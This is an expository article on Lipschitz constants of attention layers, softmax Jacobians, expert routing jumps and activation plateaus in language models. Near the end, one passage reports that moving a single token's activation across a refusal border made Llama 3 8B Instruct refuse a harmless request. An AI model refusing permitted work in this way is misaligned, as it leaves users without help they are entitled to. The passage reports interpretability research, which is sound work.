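# Lipschitz constants of attention and why localised computations make neural networks non-smooth

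## Attention, Jacobians and Lipschitz constants

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which the function can magnify a difference between two inputs. If the constant is 3, the output moves at most three times as far as the input. The constant is named after the German mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz (1832–1903). Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, trace the inequality that defines it to his 1864 work on Fourier series, where it had a slightly more general form, and to his later search for conditions under which a differential equation has exactly one solution.

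In machine learning, the Lipschitz constant measures how sensitive a neural network is to changes in its input. It is awkward to apply to attention, the mechanism that combines information from different words in a language model. Attention can pick out one item among many, and any smooth function that does this must switch between items somewhere. The function is steep near the switch and may be almost flat everywhere else. The Lipschitz constant reflects the worst case over all inputs, so it can be many orders of magnitude larger than the sensitivity at a typical input.

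### How an attention layer computes its output

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector of d numbers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the architecture with d = 512. An attention layer takes n such vectors, where n is the sequence length, and returns n new ones.

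The layer multiplies each token vector by three learned matrices, which gives every token a query, a key and a value. Queries and keys serve only for matching; the values carry the content that the layer passes on. For one query, the layer computes the dot product with every key and divides by √dₖ, where dₖ is the number of entries in a key. The result is the attention logit, a number that measures how well the query matches the key. The softmax function then turns the logits z₁, …, zₙ of that query into attention weights,

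pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ)),

which are never negative and sum to one. The output for the token is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight.

This example uses invented numbers for three tokens, "cat", "sat" and "down", and follows the query of "sat", which is (2, 1, 1, 0). Each key has four entries, so the divisor is √4 = 2.

| Token | Key | Dot product | Attention logit | Attention weight | Value |
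|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 1, 1, 0) | 4 | 2 | 0.665 | (1, 0) |
| sat | (0, 1, 1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0.245 | (0, 1) |
| down | (0, 0, 0, 2) | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | (1, 1) |

The output for "sat" is 0.665 · (1, 0) + 0.245 · (0, 1) + 0.090 · (1, 1) = (0.755, 0.335), a blend in which "cat" has the most weight. The logit margin, meaning the largest logit minus the second largest, is 1. Multiplying all three logits by 5 raises the margin to 5 and gives "cat" 99.3% of the weight, so the output becomes (0.993, 0.007), nearly the value of "cat" alone. A common factor like this 5 is called an inverse temperature and is usually written β. Attention is called peaked when one key has nearly all the weight, and one-hot in the limit where that key has all of it.

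The division by √dₖ is meant to keep attention from becoming peaked too early. If the entries of a query and a key are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance dₖ. With 64-entry keys, as in Vaswani et al., a typical dot product has a magnitude of about 8, and a gap of 8 between two logits makes one weight about 3,000 times the other. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that unscaled dot products push the softmax into regions where its gradients are extremely small. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, gives the same reason, describing the problem as a temperature that is too low. The division only fixes the scale for random vectors, so training can still bring back large logits by enlarging the query and key matrices.

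Real layers have a few more parts. Vaswani and colleagues ran eight attention computations, called heads, in parallel and combined their outputs using another matrix. In models that generate text, a mask removes later tokens from the sum, so the output for a token depends only on that token and the ones before it.

If Q and K are the query and key matrices, token x has query Qx and token y has key Ky, so their logit is yᵀAx, where A = KᵀQ/√dₖ is the query-key matrix. The logit is bilinear, meaning linear in each token separately, so doubling the length of every token quadruples every logit. A change in a token affects the output in two ways. It changes the values linearly, and it changes the attention weights by an amount that depends on the lengths of the other tokens.

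### Lipschitz constants on the line

The global Lipschitz constant of a function f is the smallest K for which

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ K ‖x − y‖

holds for all inputs x and y. Some functions have no such K. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, illustrate the difference with functions of one variable, where the constant is just the steepest slope.

The slope of tanh, an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1, is 1 − tanh²(x). The slope reaches its maximum of 1 at x = 0, so tanh has a global Lipschitz constant of 1. This constant is close to the actual slope only near x = 0. At x = 3 the slope is about 0.01, and at x = 10 it is about 0.000000008. Even for this simple function, the global constant is more than a hundred million times the slope at x = 10.

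The exponential function is its own derivative, so its slope grows without limit and it has no global Lipschitz constant. On a bounded interval from a to b, it has the constant exp(b), which is about 2.7 on the interval from 0 to 1 and about 22,000 on the interval from 0 to 10. The interval only needs an upper bound for this to hold. Such a constant is called a Lipschitz constant on a set, and it satisfies the same inequality with x and y restricted to that set. Because it depends on the set as well as the function, it matters which set a quoted constant belongs to.

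Kim and colleagues proved that dot-product attention, like exp, has no global Lipschitz constant. It does have one on any closed ball, because it is continuously differentiable. Functions that aren't differentiable everywhere may not have one even there. For example, the square root of |x| gets arbitrarily steep near zero, so it has no Lipschitz constant on any interval around zero.

The local Lipschitz constant describes a function at a single input. For a function of one real variable, it is the absolute value of the slope there. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (Castin, Ablin and Peyré, 2023) uses the term this way, but *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025) uses it for a constant over an open set of inputs. The single-input meaning is more useful for comparing a typical input with the worst one, and the term "constant on a set" already covers the broader meaning.

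### Jacobians and norms

For a function with many inputs and outputs, the Jacobian plays the role of the slope. It is the matrix J of all partial derivatives, with one row per output and one column per input. A small change δ in the input changes the output by approximately Jδ, and the size of that change depends on the direction of δ. J maps the ball of all input changes of length at most 1 to an ellipsoid. The length of the ellipsoid's longest half-axis is the spectral norm of J, also called its largest singular value, and it is the largest factor by which J stretches any vector. With Euclidean lengths, the local Lipschitz constant at x is the spectral norm of the Jacobian at x.

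For a continuously differentiable function on a convex set such as a ball, the Lipschitz constant on the set equals the supremum (the least upper bound) of the local constants inside it. The straight line between any two points x and y in the set stays inside the set. Along this line, the output changes at a rate of at most the largest Jacobian norm on it, so the total change is at most that norm times the distance between x and y. The constant on the set also can't be smaller than any local constant, because when two points are offset in the direction that J stretches most, the ratio of output change to distance approaches the local constant as the points get closer together.

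The argument needs the straight line between any two points in the set to stay inside it, so the set must be convex. Castin and colleagues state the result for any open and connected set, which is too broad. For example, on a flat ring with a thin cut through it, the angle around the centre changes slowly everywhere, yet two points on opposite sides of the cut can almost touch while their angles differ by nearly 360 degrees. The result does hold for tokens in a ball, which is the case covered by their bounds on attention.

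Computing the Jacobian at one input in a set gives a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant over that set, but an upper bound needs an argument that covers every input in the set. A computed upper bound that is proven to hold is called a certificate.

All of these numbers depend on how one measures length. In Euclidean length, the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) stretches vectors by at most 1.618. In the maximum norm, where the size of a vector is its largest absolute entry, the matrix stretches vectors by at most 2, its largest row sum of absolute values. For a square matrix of width 512, the two numbers can differ by a factor of up to √512, or about 22.6, in either direction.

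Attention requires a second choice, between measuring changes in single tokens and measuring them over the whole sequence. Castin and colleagues measure the whole sequence with the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared token lengths. Suppose all n outputs copy token 1. If token 1 moves by a distance of 1, every output also moves by 1. The largest single-token change is still 1, so there is no magnification in that norm. In the Frobenius norm, the output change is √n, which is 32 for a sequence of 1,024 tokens. The single-token norm suits questions about one prediction, and the Frobenius norm suits questions about the layer's whole output. Papers on attention use both norms, so their bounds are not always directly comparable.

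### Normalisation layers and residual connections

Attention layers rarely receive arbitrary vectors, because transformers normalise their tokens. Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016) introduced LayerNorm in *Layer Normalization*. It subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each entry by a learned gain and adds a learned bias. RMSNorm skips the mean and the bias. It divides the vector by its root mean square, √((x₁² + … + x_d²)/d), and multiplies by the gains. In *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, Zhang and Sennrich (2019) found that RMSNorm performs about as well as LayerNorm and cuts running time by 7% to 64%, depending on the model.

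*Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves that the output of RMSNorm always lies on an ellipsoid around the origin whose shape depends only on the gains. This gives an upper bound R, the token radius, on the length of the vectors that enter the attention layer, so attention has a finite Lipschitz constant on the inputs it can receive. That constant need not be small, because a logit can be as large as R² times the spectral norm of A. With d = 512 and all gains equal to 1, R is √512, about 22.6, and R² is 512.

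Normalisation is also steep near the zero vector, though tokens of ordinary length are far from it. Because normalisation divides by the vector's length, its slope would otherwise grow without bound as that length approached zero, so implementations add a small constant ε under the root. The formula in *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks* (2026) includes this constant, and the accompanying code sets it to one millionth. With gains of 1, the slope at the zero vector is then 1/√ε, or 1,000.

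A residual connection adds a block's input to its output, so the block computes x + f(x) instead of f(x). He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) introduced it in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* to make very deep networks trainable. If f has Lipschitz constant c, the block's constant is at most 1 + c, as Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) note in their review, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*. The original transformer normalised after the addition. Since GPT-2, according to Hanada, most large language models have normalised the input of f instead, which leaves the shortcut path untouched and makes deep networks more stable to train. In both designs, the input to attention comes from a normalisation layer.

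### What a bound is good for

The most direct use of a Lipschitz bound is to guarantee robustness. Suppose a classifier gives its top class a score of 5 and the runner-up a score of 2, and its vector of scores has Lipschitz constant L = 10 in the Euclidean norm. The difference between two scores then has constant at most 10√2, so no change to the input shorter than 3/(10√2), about 0.21, can alter the predicted class. Brau and colleagues build their tutorial on this calculation. The guarantee covers every perturbation within this radius, including those that no attacker has tried, and requires only a single run of the network once L is known. With L = 10,000 the guarantee still holds, but the radius shrinks to 0.0002, which is too small to be of much use. Multiplying the constants of the layers takes little computation but tends to give values of L that are far too large.

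Invertible models also need a bound on the Lipschitz constant. Kim and colleagues use the fact that a residual block y = x + f(x) is invertible whenever f has a Lipschitz constant c below 1. We can recover x from y by starting with any guess and repeatedly replacing it with y − f(guess). Each round multiplies the error by at most c, so with c = 0.5, ten rounds reduce it at least a thousandfold. If c is 1 or more, this guarantee no longer holds, though the block may still be invertible.

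Both uses concern sensitivity to inputs, with the weights fixed. During training the weights change, so sensitivity to the weights matters too. In a single linear layer, f(x) = Wx, changing the input by δ changes the output by Wδ, so sensitivity to the input depends on the size of the weights. Changing the weights by ΔW changes the output by ΔWx, so sensitivity to the weights depends on the length of the input. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, connect sensitivity to inputs with robustness, and sensitivity to weights with stable training, storing weights at low precision, and privacy methods that add noise to the weights.

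In a deep network, sensitivity to weights is hard to separate from sensitivity to inputs. Updating the weights of an early layer changes its output, which changes the input to every layer above it. A steep attention layer near the top can therefore magnify the effect of a small weight update near the bottom.

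## Why picking out one item makes a function steep

If two inputs lie a distance d apart and a function's outputs there differ by h, the function's Lipschitz constant is at least h/d, because any smaller constant would violate the definition for that pair. If the function is also differentiable, its local Lipschitz constant is at least h/d somewhere on the straight line between the two inputs. Both bounds hold regardless of how the function computes its outputs.

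### A narrow bump built from ReLUs

Any computation that responds only in a small region supplies such a pair of inputs, one inside the region and one just outside. A simple case is a bump built from ReLUs. A ReLU returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, and many networks apply it between their linear layers. Three of them make a triangular bump with centre c, height h and half-width w:

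b(x) = (h/w) · [ReLU(x − c + w) − 2 ReLU(x − c) + ReLU(x − c − w)].

Left of c − w, all three terms are zero. Between c − w and c, only the first is nonzero, so the function rises with slope h/w. At c the second term changes the slope to −h/w, and at c + w the third returns it to zero. With h = 1 and w = 0.001, the slope has magnitude 1,000 on the two flanks, which cover 0.2% of the interval from 0 to 1, and is zero elsewhere. Someone who measured the slope at 100 random inputs would miss the bump about four times out of five.

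The contrast grows with the number of dimensions. In 512 dimensions, a bump that fills a ball of radius 0.1 takes up a fraction 10⁻⁵¹² of the volume of the unit ball around it, yet its Lipschitz constant is at least 10h. Giving the bump a flat top makes it steeper, because it then has to fall from h to zero across a narrower rim. The constant can be lowered only by making the bump lower or letting it spread over neighbouring inputs.

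### Attention with two keys

Attention does its picking out with the softmax, and with two keys the whole calculation fits on a few lines. Take a query q and two keys k₁ and k₂ with values v₁ and v₂. Hold the keys and values fixed, and let the inverse temperature β absorb the usual division by √dₖ, so that the logits are βq·k₁ and βq·k₂. The attention weights then depend only on β and the gap g = q·(k₁ − k₂). The first key gets the weight

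p₁ = exp(βq·k₁) / (exp(βq·k₁) + exp(βq·k₂)) = 1/(1 + exp(−βg)) = σ(βg),

where σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The output is v₂ + σ(βg)(v₁ − v₂), which moves along the straight line from v₂ to v₁ as the gap goes from very negative to very positive.

The sigmoid's derivative is σ(1 − σ), so by the chain rule the Jacobian with respect to the query is

βσ(βg)(1 − σ(βg)) · (v₁ − v₂)(k₁ − k₂)ᵀ.

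Only the part of a query change that points along k₁ − k₂ has any effect, and it moves the output only along v₁ − v₂. The spectral norm of this matrix is βσ(βg)(1 − σ(βg))‖k₁ − k₂‖‖v₁ − v₂‖. Since σ(1 − σ) is largest at 1/2, where it equals 1/4, the slope peaks at the tie, g = 0, with the value

β‖k₁ − k₂‖‖v₁ − v₂‖/4.

The growth comes from β and from the distances between keys and between values. The softmax does not contribute to it, because its slope as a function of its logits never exceeds one half.

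The sigmoid is 0.1 at −ln 9 and 0.9 at ln 9, so p₁ goes from 10% to 90% while the gap changes by 2 ln 9/β, or about 4.39/β. If the two keys differ by a vector of length 1, the query has to move that same distance. In the table, the two keys differ by a vector of length 1, and so do the two values. The last two columns are calculated for gaps spread evenly between −1 and 1.

| β | 10–90% width | Slope at the tie | Slope at g = 0.2 | Mean slope | Median slope |
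|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.39 | 0.25 | 0.248 | 0.231 | 0.235 |
| 10 | 0.439 | 2.5 | 1.05 | 0.500 | 0.066 |
| 100 | 0.0439 | 25 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.500 | 2 × 10⁻²⁰ |

From β = 1 to β = 100, the worst-case slope rises a hundredfold, while the median slope falls by nineteen orders of magnitude. The mean hardly changes after β = 10, because the output moves from v₂ to v₁ whatever β is, so the slopes along the way always add up to the same distance. Increasing β concentrates that change in a thinner layer around the tie. Outside the layer, the slope is almost zero, so there is almost no gradient for training.

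The gap g at an input limits how steep attention can be there, whatever the value of β. With u = βg, the slope is uσ(u)(1 − σ(u))/g. The numerator is at most about 0.224, reached at u ≈ 1.54, so the slope cannot exceed about 0.224/g. At g = 0.2 the limit is 1.12, which attention reaches at β ≈ 7.7, when the favoured key has 82% of the weight. Increasing β further reduces the slope at this input. By the same bound, a slope of 25 requires a gap below 0.009.

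As β goes to infinity, the output becomes v₁ for every positive gap, v₂ for every negative gap, and their midpoint at the tie. This limit is called hard-max attention. Its slope is zero at every query that isn't tied, but its output still changes by ‖v₁ − v₂‖ across the tie. This change occurs over arbitrarily small distances, so h/d has no upper bound and the function has no Lipschitz constant on any ball around a tied query.

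Castin and colleagues proved a corresponding result for whole attention layers, where the keys and values can change as well. They fixed the sequence length n and let the token radius R grow, which enlarges the logits much as raising β does. Except on a set of inputs with measure zero (one that a random draw from a continuous distribution hits with probability zero), the local Lipschitz constant stays below C√n, where C does not depend on R. The factor √n arises because many outputs can copy the same token when attention is one-hot. The bound describes the limit of large R, and an input close to a tie may need an enormous R before the bound holds.

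### Why long sequences need large logits

Nothing so far forces β to be large. Sequence length does. Suppose the logit of one target key exceeds those of n − 1 equal rivals by a margin m. The target's weight is exp(m)/(exp(m) + n − 1), and it reaches 90% when

m = ln(9(n − 1)).

This is 2.2 with a single rival, 9.1 at n = 1,000 and 16.0 at n = 1,000,000. It grows with n because softmax gives every rival a positive weight, and these small weights add up.

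In practice, the rivals' logits are not equal. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) treats them as random and still finds that the margin grows like ln n. If they follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the target's required lead over their average increases by about s²/2, because the few highest rivals contribute most of the competing weight. This logarithmic growth depends on the softmax. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) compares softmax with α-entmax, an alternative that can give a key a weight of exactly zero. With α = 1.5, a target that leads all its rivals by 2 receives all the weight at any sequence length.

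Length alone adds fairly little steepness. Going from a thousand tokens to a million raises the required margin by about three quarters. Keys that are hard to tell apart add much more. If the query's dot product with the target exceeds its dot products with the rivals by only 0.1, β has to be 91 at a thousand tokens and 160 at a million. At those values, the two-key formula with unit differences gives slopes of 23 and 40 respectively where two leading keys tie.

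In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025) proved that a transformer with fixed weights must eventually fail to supply the margin as the number of items n grows. They start from a short lemma that if all n logits lie within a range of width δ, every attention weight lies between exp(−δ)/n and exp(δ)/n. The upper bound comes from placing one logit at the top of the range and treating all n terms in the denominator as if they were at the bottom. With δ fixed, every weight therefore shrinks like 1/n, which they call dispersion.

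The theorem extends this to every head in a transformer, under four assumptions:

- The input features come from a finite vocabulary.
- All layers are continuous.
- The temperature, which is 1/β, is fixed and above zero.
- The heads are global, meaning that they attend over the whole input.

The embeddings of a finite vocabulary fit inside a closed, bounded region. Continuous feedforward layers map such a region to another closed, bounded region, and attention averages its value vectors, so its outputs stay within their convex hull. The queries, keys and logits therefore stay bounded however long the input is. If the largest and smallest logits differ by at most δ, every attention weight in the head falls below ε once the input length n exceeds exp(δ)/ε.

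The context length at which this matters depends on δ. Veličković and colleagues fed a source file of about 4,000 tokens to two of Google's Gemma models and recorded the difference between the largest and smallest logit in each head. The average was 5.69 in Gemma 2B and 5.82 in Gemma 7B, with maxima of 14.78 and 32.74. At 4,000 tokens, a spread of 5.69 cannot put more than about 7% of the weight on one token, while a spread of 14.78 allows 99.8%. A spread of 14.78 would still allow 90% at about 290,000 tokens, and a spread of 32.74 would allow it at about 18 trillion. If the spreads on this one file are representative, the theorem meaningfully limits an average head but has little practical effect on the sharpest ones.

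A larger spread δ needs larger weights or longer tokens. Veličković and colleagues bounded δ by twice the product of the two tokens' lengths and the largest singular values of the query and key matrices. With the query-key matrix A and token radius R, the bound becomes 2R² times the spectral norm of A. For R² = 512, a norm of 0.009 is enough in principle to put 90% of the attention weight on one token among a thousand, and 0.016 is enough among a million. These norms are small, but the calculation assumes that the tokens point exactly in the directions that A stretches most.

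To see dispersion in practice, Veličković and colleagues trained a network with a single attention head to find the largest item in a set. Each item had a priority drawn evenly from 0 to 1 and one of ten classes, and the network had to name the class of the item with the highest priority. Training sets had 5 to 16 items. Averaged over ten training runs, accuracy on larger sets fell steadily:

| Items | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 |
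|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98.6% | 94.3% | 81.3% | 53.8% | 22.6% | 12.4% |

Guessing would give 10%. Lowering the temperature for heads with high attention entropy helped only slightly, giving 57.7% at 1,024 items and 14.0% at 16,384.

The task itself also gets steeper as the number of items grows. The correct answer can flip when the two highest priorities cross, and the expected gap between them is 1/(n + 1) for n uniformly distributed priorities, which is 0.059 for 16 items and 0.00006 for 16,384. If the logit were simply β times the priority, β would have to be about 37 for 16 items and 36,000 for 16,384 to give the top item 90% of the weight against the runner-up alone at that gap. A network can stretch the priorities before it compares them, but then the stretching has to be steep.

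This also explains why theorists disagree about how β should grow with n. Hayase and Karakida (2026) showed in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* that the required growth depends on how many other logits lie within each distance of the maximum. They recovered earlier laws of √(log n), log n and (log n)² as special cases. When the other logits are a fixed distance below the maximum, β must grow as log n. Independent normally distributed logits need only √(log n), because the gap between the largest and the average widens as n grows. Evenly distributed priorities require β to grow much faster than any of these laws, since the number of priorities close to the maximum grows in proportion to n.

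Too large a β also causes a problem. *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simplified model in which the critical value of β is log n. All tokens collapse towards one direction if β is below this value, while above it attention becomes the identity, so tokens stop exchanging information.

*Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these measurements. It used a model with 0.6 billion parameters, trained on 256 documents at a time to read a collection and output the code of the document that answers a query. On the search benchmark MS MARCO, the model's first choice was right 95.8% of the time with 500 documents and 0.2% with 10,000, about a million tokens. In layer 19, the right document's share of the attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01 as the collection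 grew, while the size of the output barely changed. At every collection size, individual heads still ranked the right document first more often than the model output its code, so part of the information was present in the heads and the softmax diluted it. Multiplying the logits by a factor proportional to the logarithm of the number of documents, and letting some layers attend to only a few documents, raised the score with 10,000 documents from 0.2% to 20.0%. A conventional retriever built from the same base model scored 20.2%.

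### Gates and expert routing

The same trade-off appears wherever a network switches something on or off. A gate multiplies a vector v by σ(w·x + b), a number between 0 and 1. This is two-key attention with one value set to zero. For a fixed v, the output's steepest slope is ‖w‖‖v‖/4, so a gate that opens within a short distance needs a large w.

Mixture-of-experts models go all the way to the hard limit. In place of one feedforward block they have many, called experts. A router scores the experts for each token, keeps the k highest scores and runs only those experts, which saves computation. Tran Huu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, write the output as

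f(x) = Σ Gᵢ(x)Eᵢ(x),

where the sum runs over the selected experts Eᵢ, and the weights Gᵢ are the softmax of the selected scores alone. As long as the selection stays the same, this function is smooth. It can jump where the k-th and (k+1)-th scores tie.

At the tie the two experts have equal scores, so swapping one for the other doesn't change any of the weights. The output therefore jumps by the weight of the last selected expert times the distance between the two experts' outputs. That weight is 1 when k = 1, and 0.12 when k = 2 and the leading expert's score is 2 above the tied score.

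Making the router smoother does not remove the jump. *Sparsity Saves Compute, Not Samples* (2026) gives an example with two experts that always output 1 and −1, and a gate whose weight changes at a rate of at most 3/4 as its parameter θ varies. If both experts run, the weighted output is ½θ² sin(x/θ), which is tiny for small θ and Lipschitz in θ. If only the top expert runs, the output is the sign of sin(x/θ), because hard selection depends only on which expert has the larger weight, not on how much larger it is. At x = 1, moving θ from 0.01 to 0.02 flips this output between 1 and −1 sixteen times, while the weighted output stays within 0.0002 of zero.

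Exact ties have measure zero, as Tran Huu and colleagues note, but near-ties occupy a nonzero volume. In a 512-dimensional ball of radius r, the points within ε of one plane through the centre make up about 18ε/r of the volume. Thirty-two experts form 496 pairs that could tie. Even when ε/r is one in a million, the bound from Tran Huu and colleagues therefore allows up to 0.9% of the ball to lie that close to a switch. The true share is smaller, because a tie affects the selection only if it falls at the cut-off between selected and unselected experts.

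Tran Huu and colleagues then measured the jump in an image classifier that was trained on the CIFAR-10 dataset and runs 4 of its 32 experts. They compared the output of its third layer on the two sides of a border and found that the difference did not shrink as the step across got smaller. They had picked a point with a large jump, so the experiment shows that such jumps exist but not how big they usually are. Their remedy phases an expert in gradually once its score comes within a small distance of the k-th. This makes the output continuous, but it still changes by the same amount within a narrow strip.

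In a language model with 16 experts, this smoothing lowered test perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 35.5 to 34.4. The smoothing also ran half an extra expert on average, which could explain some of the gain. When Tran Huu and colleagues faded the smoothing out during training and tested with ordinary top-2 routing, perplexity was still 34.6, so most of the gain remained without the extra computation at test time.

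Rounding errors can push large models across these borders. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares Qwen3-30B-A3B in two software engines, one built for generating text and one for training. The engines add numbers in different orders and so round differently. On answers to 2,048 mathematics problems, about 10% of routing decisions differed between the engines, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer.

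The effect on the predictions was much smaller than those percentages suggest. Ma and colleagues estimated the KL divergence between the two engines' output probabilities, which is zero when the distributions agree. It was 0.0015, against 0.00064 for a smaller model without experts. Forcing the training engine to reuse the other engine's recorded choices lowered it to 0.00075, so the flips account for most of the excess. A typical flip does little harm, presumably because it exchanges the experts with the lowest weight among those selected. Large disagreements matter more, and reusing the choices made tokens with them about ten times rarer. With top-1 routing the exchanged expert has all the weight, and *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) calls the same fix the most important change specific to expert models for stable reinforcement learning.

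### Flat regions with sharp borders in language models

Trained language models show a similar pattern of flat stretches and sudden changes in their output when the residual stream is altered. The residual stream is the running vector for each token, to which every block adds its output. In their *Interim research report* (2024), Heimersheim and Mendel found that small changes to this vector in GPT-2 had little effect on the model's output until the changes reached a certain size. Heimersheim and Mendel called the flat stretch an activation plateau.

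In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) repeated the test on two OLMo models and three Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They took the last token's vector after the first layer for each of two prompts, called these vectors A and B, and replaced A with A + α(B − A) for 50 values of α between 0 and 1. For each value, they ran the remaining layers and measured how far the final vector had moved, relative to the distance it moved at α = 1. If the model responded evenly, plotting this relative distance against α would give a straight line with slope 1.

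For unrelated prompts, the curve was flat at both ends with a sharp jump in between. Across 1,000 pairs of ten-token prompts from English books, the jump was sharper in larger models. It also became sharper during training, and models with random weights gave nearly straight lines, so the models learn this pattern. Janiak and colleagues mention similar results for GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, with Gemma as an exception.

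They interpret the flat regions as groups of prompts with similar meaning, but their data support a narrower reading, that one layer into the network the regions may mostly correspond to which token came last. In Qwen2-0.5B, pairs of prompts whose steepest slope was below 1.2 consistently ended in the same token, and pairs with slopes above 10 ended in different ones. Many of the low-slope pairs had nothing else in common.

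In the one model where researchers separated the causes, these borders came from the feedforward blocks, not from peaked attention. Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, interpolated between prompts in GPT-2 Large while freezing parts of the network. Freezing the attention outputs at their averages changed the plateaus little, but freezing the outputs of the feedforward blocks removed them. A version of the model without LayerNorm still had plateaus. The norm of the feedforward blocks' Jacobians spiked clearly at the border, so the steepness there is local in the same sense as in the two-key example.

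Shinkle and Heimersheim also found that the plateaus build up gradually, with each layer making the flat parts flatter and the border sharper. Modest slopes can produce this effect by compounding over many layers. If each of 35 layers had a slope of 1.1 at the border and 0.9 on the plateaus, the whole stack would have a slope of about 28 at the border and 0.025 on the plateaus. The experiment covers one older model and moves only the last token, so it doesn't rule out a larger role for attention elsewhere.

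The distance to the border depends on direction. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, studied six models with up to 9 billion parameters, including Gemma-2-9B. They rotated the vector after an early layer without changing its length and recorded the angle at which the response near the end of the network passed a threshold. They rotated it towards either one concept, such as gender or wealth, or a mixture of two. They found the direction for each concept by averaging the differences between matched prompts.

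If the border between two concept directions depended only on the size of a change and a fixed sensitivity for each direction, it would be an ellipse, which has exponent 2. The measured exponent was about 2.3 for concepts and about 2 for random directions. This difference appeared in all six models, but it is small. For two equally sensitive concepts, an exponent of 2.3 means that a change mixing them evenly has to be only about 5% larger than a change along one of them before the plateau ends.

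In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) mapped the borders between pairs of real activations in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. They moved along a circle through both activations and measured how fast the output of several layers changed with the angle. Dividing this speed by the circle's radius gives the stretch in one direction, which is a lower bound on the local Lipschitz constant. Real activations sat in regions of low stretch, with a barrier of high stretch between them. Artificial vectors with the same mean and covariance as real ones also sat in regions of low stretch, but two of them usually shared the same region.

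When a real pair was compared with an artificial one, the real pair had the higher barrier 94% to 99.6% of the time, depending on the model and the type of artificial vector. Barrier height alone could therefore distinguish them, while the slope at the activation itself could not. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, Finlayson and colleagues found two such regions along a direction linked to refusal, one for responses that comply and one for responses that refuse. Pushing a single token's activation across the border between them was enough to make the model refuse a harmless request.

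## The softmax Jacobian and the bound of one half

The bound of one half on the softmax's slope, mentioned in the two-key example, holds for any number of keys. Reading the Jacobian as a variance gives a short proof.

### The Jacobian as a variance

An attention weight is pᵢ = exp(zᵢ)/S, where S is the sum of all the exponentials. Raising zᵢ increases both the numerator and S, and the derivative is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). Raising a different logit zⱼ increases only S, and the derivative is −pᵢpⱼ. Together these make the matrix

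J = diag(p) − ppᵀ,

where diag(p) has the weights on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and ppᵀ has the entry pᵢpⱼ in row i and column j.

A small change u in the logits changes weight i by pᵢ(uᵢ − ū), where ū = p₁u₁ + … + pₙuₙ is the weighted average of the changes. A key gains weight if its logit rises by more than this average, and its gain is proportional to the weight it already has. In the earlier example, "cat", "sat" and "down" had weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Raising the logit of "cat" by 0.1 increases its weight by about 0.022, taking 0.016 from "sat" and 0.006 from "down". Raising all three logits by 0.1 leaves the weights unchanged.

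Multiplying by u once more gives

uᵀJu = Σ pᵢuᵢ² − (Σ pᵢuᵢ)².

This is the variance of the entries of u when key i is drawn with probability pᵢ. Because J is symmetric and a variance is never negative, the spectral norm of J is the largest such variance over all vectors u of length 1.

### Why the limit is one half

The variance of a set of numbers is at most a quarter of their squared range (the largest number minus the smallest, squared). This is Popoviciu's inequality (1935), and *Flow Matching with Missing Data* (2026) has a two-line proof. The mean squared deviation is smallest around the mean, so the variance is at most the mean squared deviation around the midpoint of the range. Every number lies within half the range of that midpoint, so the mean squared deviation around it is at most a quarter of the squared range.

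A vector of length 1 has a range of at most √2, because its largest entry a and smallest entry b satisfy (a − b)² ≤ 2(a² + b²) ≤ 2. The variance is therefore at most 2/4, or one half. Luo and colleagues prove the bound the same way. The variance equals one half when two keys each hold half the weight and u raises one logit and lowers the other by the same amount. If an inverse temperature β multiplies the logits, the chain rule adds a factor of β and the bound becomes β/2.

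The bound of 1/2 is twice the sigmoid's maximum slope of 1/4 in the two-key example. That slope described how one weight changes with the gap between two logits. A logit change of length 1 can widen the gap by √2, and both weights move, which adds another factor of √2.

### Other norms and measured values

Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, proved that the constant is one half in every ℓr norm. To compute the ℓr norm of a vector (usually written ℓp, but p already stands for the weights here), raise the absolute value of each entry to the power r, add the results, and take the r-th root. Setting r = 2 gives the Euclidean norm, r = 1 gives the sum of absolute entries, and the limit r → ∞ gives the maximum norm.

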